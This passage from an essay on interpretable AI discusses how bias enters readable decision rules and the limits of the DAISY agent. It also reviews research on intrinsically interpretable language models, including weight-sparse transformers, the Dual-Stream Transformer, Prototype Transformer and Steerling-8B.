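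People can also write bias into readable rules. Rudin cites the Burgess model of 1928, a hand-made score for predicting parole violations, which gave a person a higher predicted risk for being a "recent immigrant". Even unbiased rules can rely on biased facts. An agent that recommends the hotel with the highest rating follows a harmless rule, but its recommendations will be unfair if guests rate hotels lower because of the owner's ethnicity.

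Wahde and Virgolin expect interactive learning to prevent such problems, since a person approves everything the agent learns. This works only if that person recognises the problem. A recruiter who thinks career gaps are a bad sign would teach the agent to penalise them.

Readable rules do have one advantage over paired tests, because an outsider who read the screening formula would see the word "gap" without having thought of it beforehand. This supports the weaker reading of Wahde and Virgolin's third premise, that understanding is the best way to spot bias.

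The most serious objection to systems like DAISY is that they can do little. The experiments with DAISY needed only 15 kinds of operation, and Wahde and Virgolin expect the number to grow slowly as tasks are added. They argue in their 2022 survey that an interpretable agent could in principle be as sophisticated as a neural one. But DAISY's interactive learning covers only single questions and answers, and nobody can write a sequence of steps in advance for every topic a general-purpose assistant discusses.

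For narrower tasks, a developer could combine the two approaches. A language model could check whether an application mentions a degree, experience and a gap, and a published formula could then compute the score. Given those three facts, the formula would explain the decision exactly. Testers would still have to check whether the language model extracted the facts equally well for all applicants.

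### Language models with readable parts

Other researchers are trying to make the language model itself easier to read. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and finds that researchers have tested most designs only at small or moderate scale and have no agreed measure of interpretability. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), models designed to be interpretable typically perform worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

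One way to make a model easier to read is to remove most of its connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI on Python code with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

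In one task, the model had to close a list of numbers with either one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and closes two levels if the average is high enough. The researchers reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close only one level. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could therefore use the explanation to predict errors on inputs that were not used to produce it, which is what Wahde and Virgolin want from an understanding of learned components.

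Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights make sense individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

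Milder constraints worsen a model's predictions less. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) separates two kinds of information that ordinary models mix. In a model with 29 million weights, the most readable version increased prediction error on new text by 8%, and the version Kerce and Fox recommend increased it by 2.5%. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attention mechanism with components that come to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman", during training.

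The largest of these models is Steerling-8B, with 8 billion weights, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built at the company Guide Labs. Before choosing a word, it splits its internal representation into concepts. The score of a possible word *y* is then an exact sum:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

Here *k* combines concepts from a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, *u* combines unnamed concepts that the model learned, ε is what the concepts fail to capture, and W_y is the list of numbers that represents the word. A user can see how much each named concept raised or lowered the score, and can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output.

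Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six other open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of readability on performance, because the models also differ in training data and design. In separate experiments on smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that the performance loss from readability did not grow with scale. But they kept the uninterpreted remainder ε because removing it hurt performance too much.

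The concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the scores, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts, and there are three times as many of those as named ones. The layers that decide which concepts are active are still an ordinary neural network, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

Bias can go unnoticed even when a concept is named. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The model would show the concept's contribution correctly, but a reader who trusted the label would not know that gender had affected the output.
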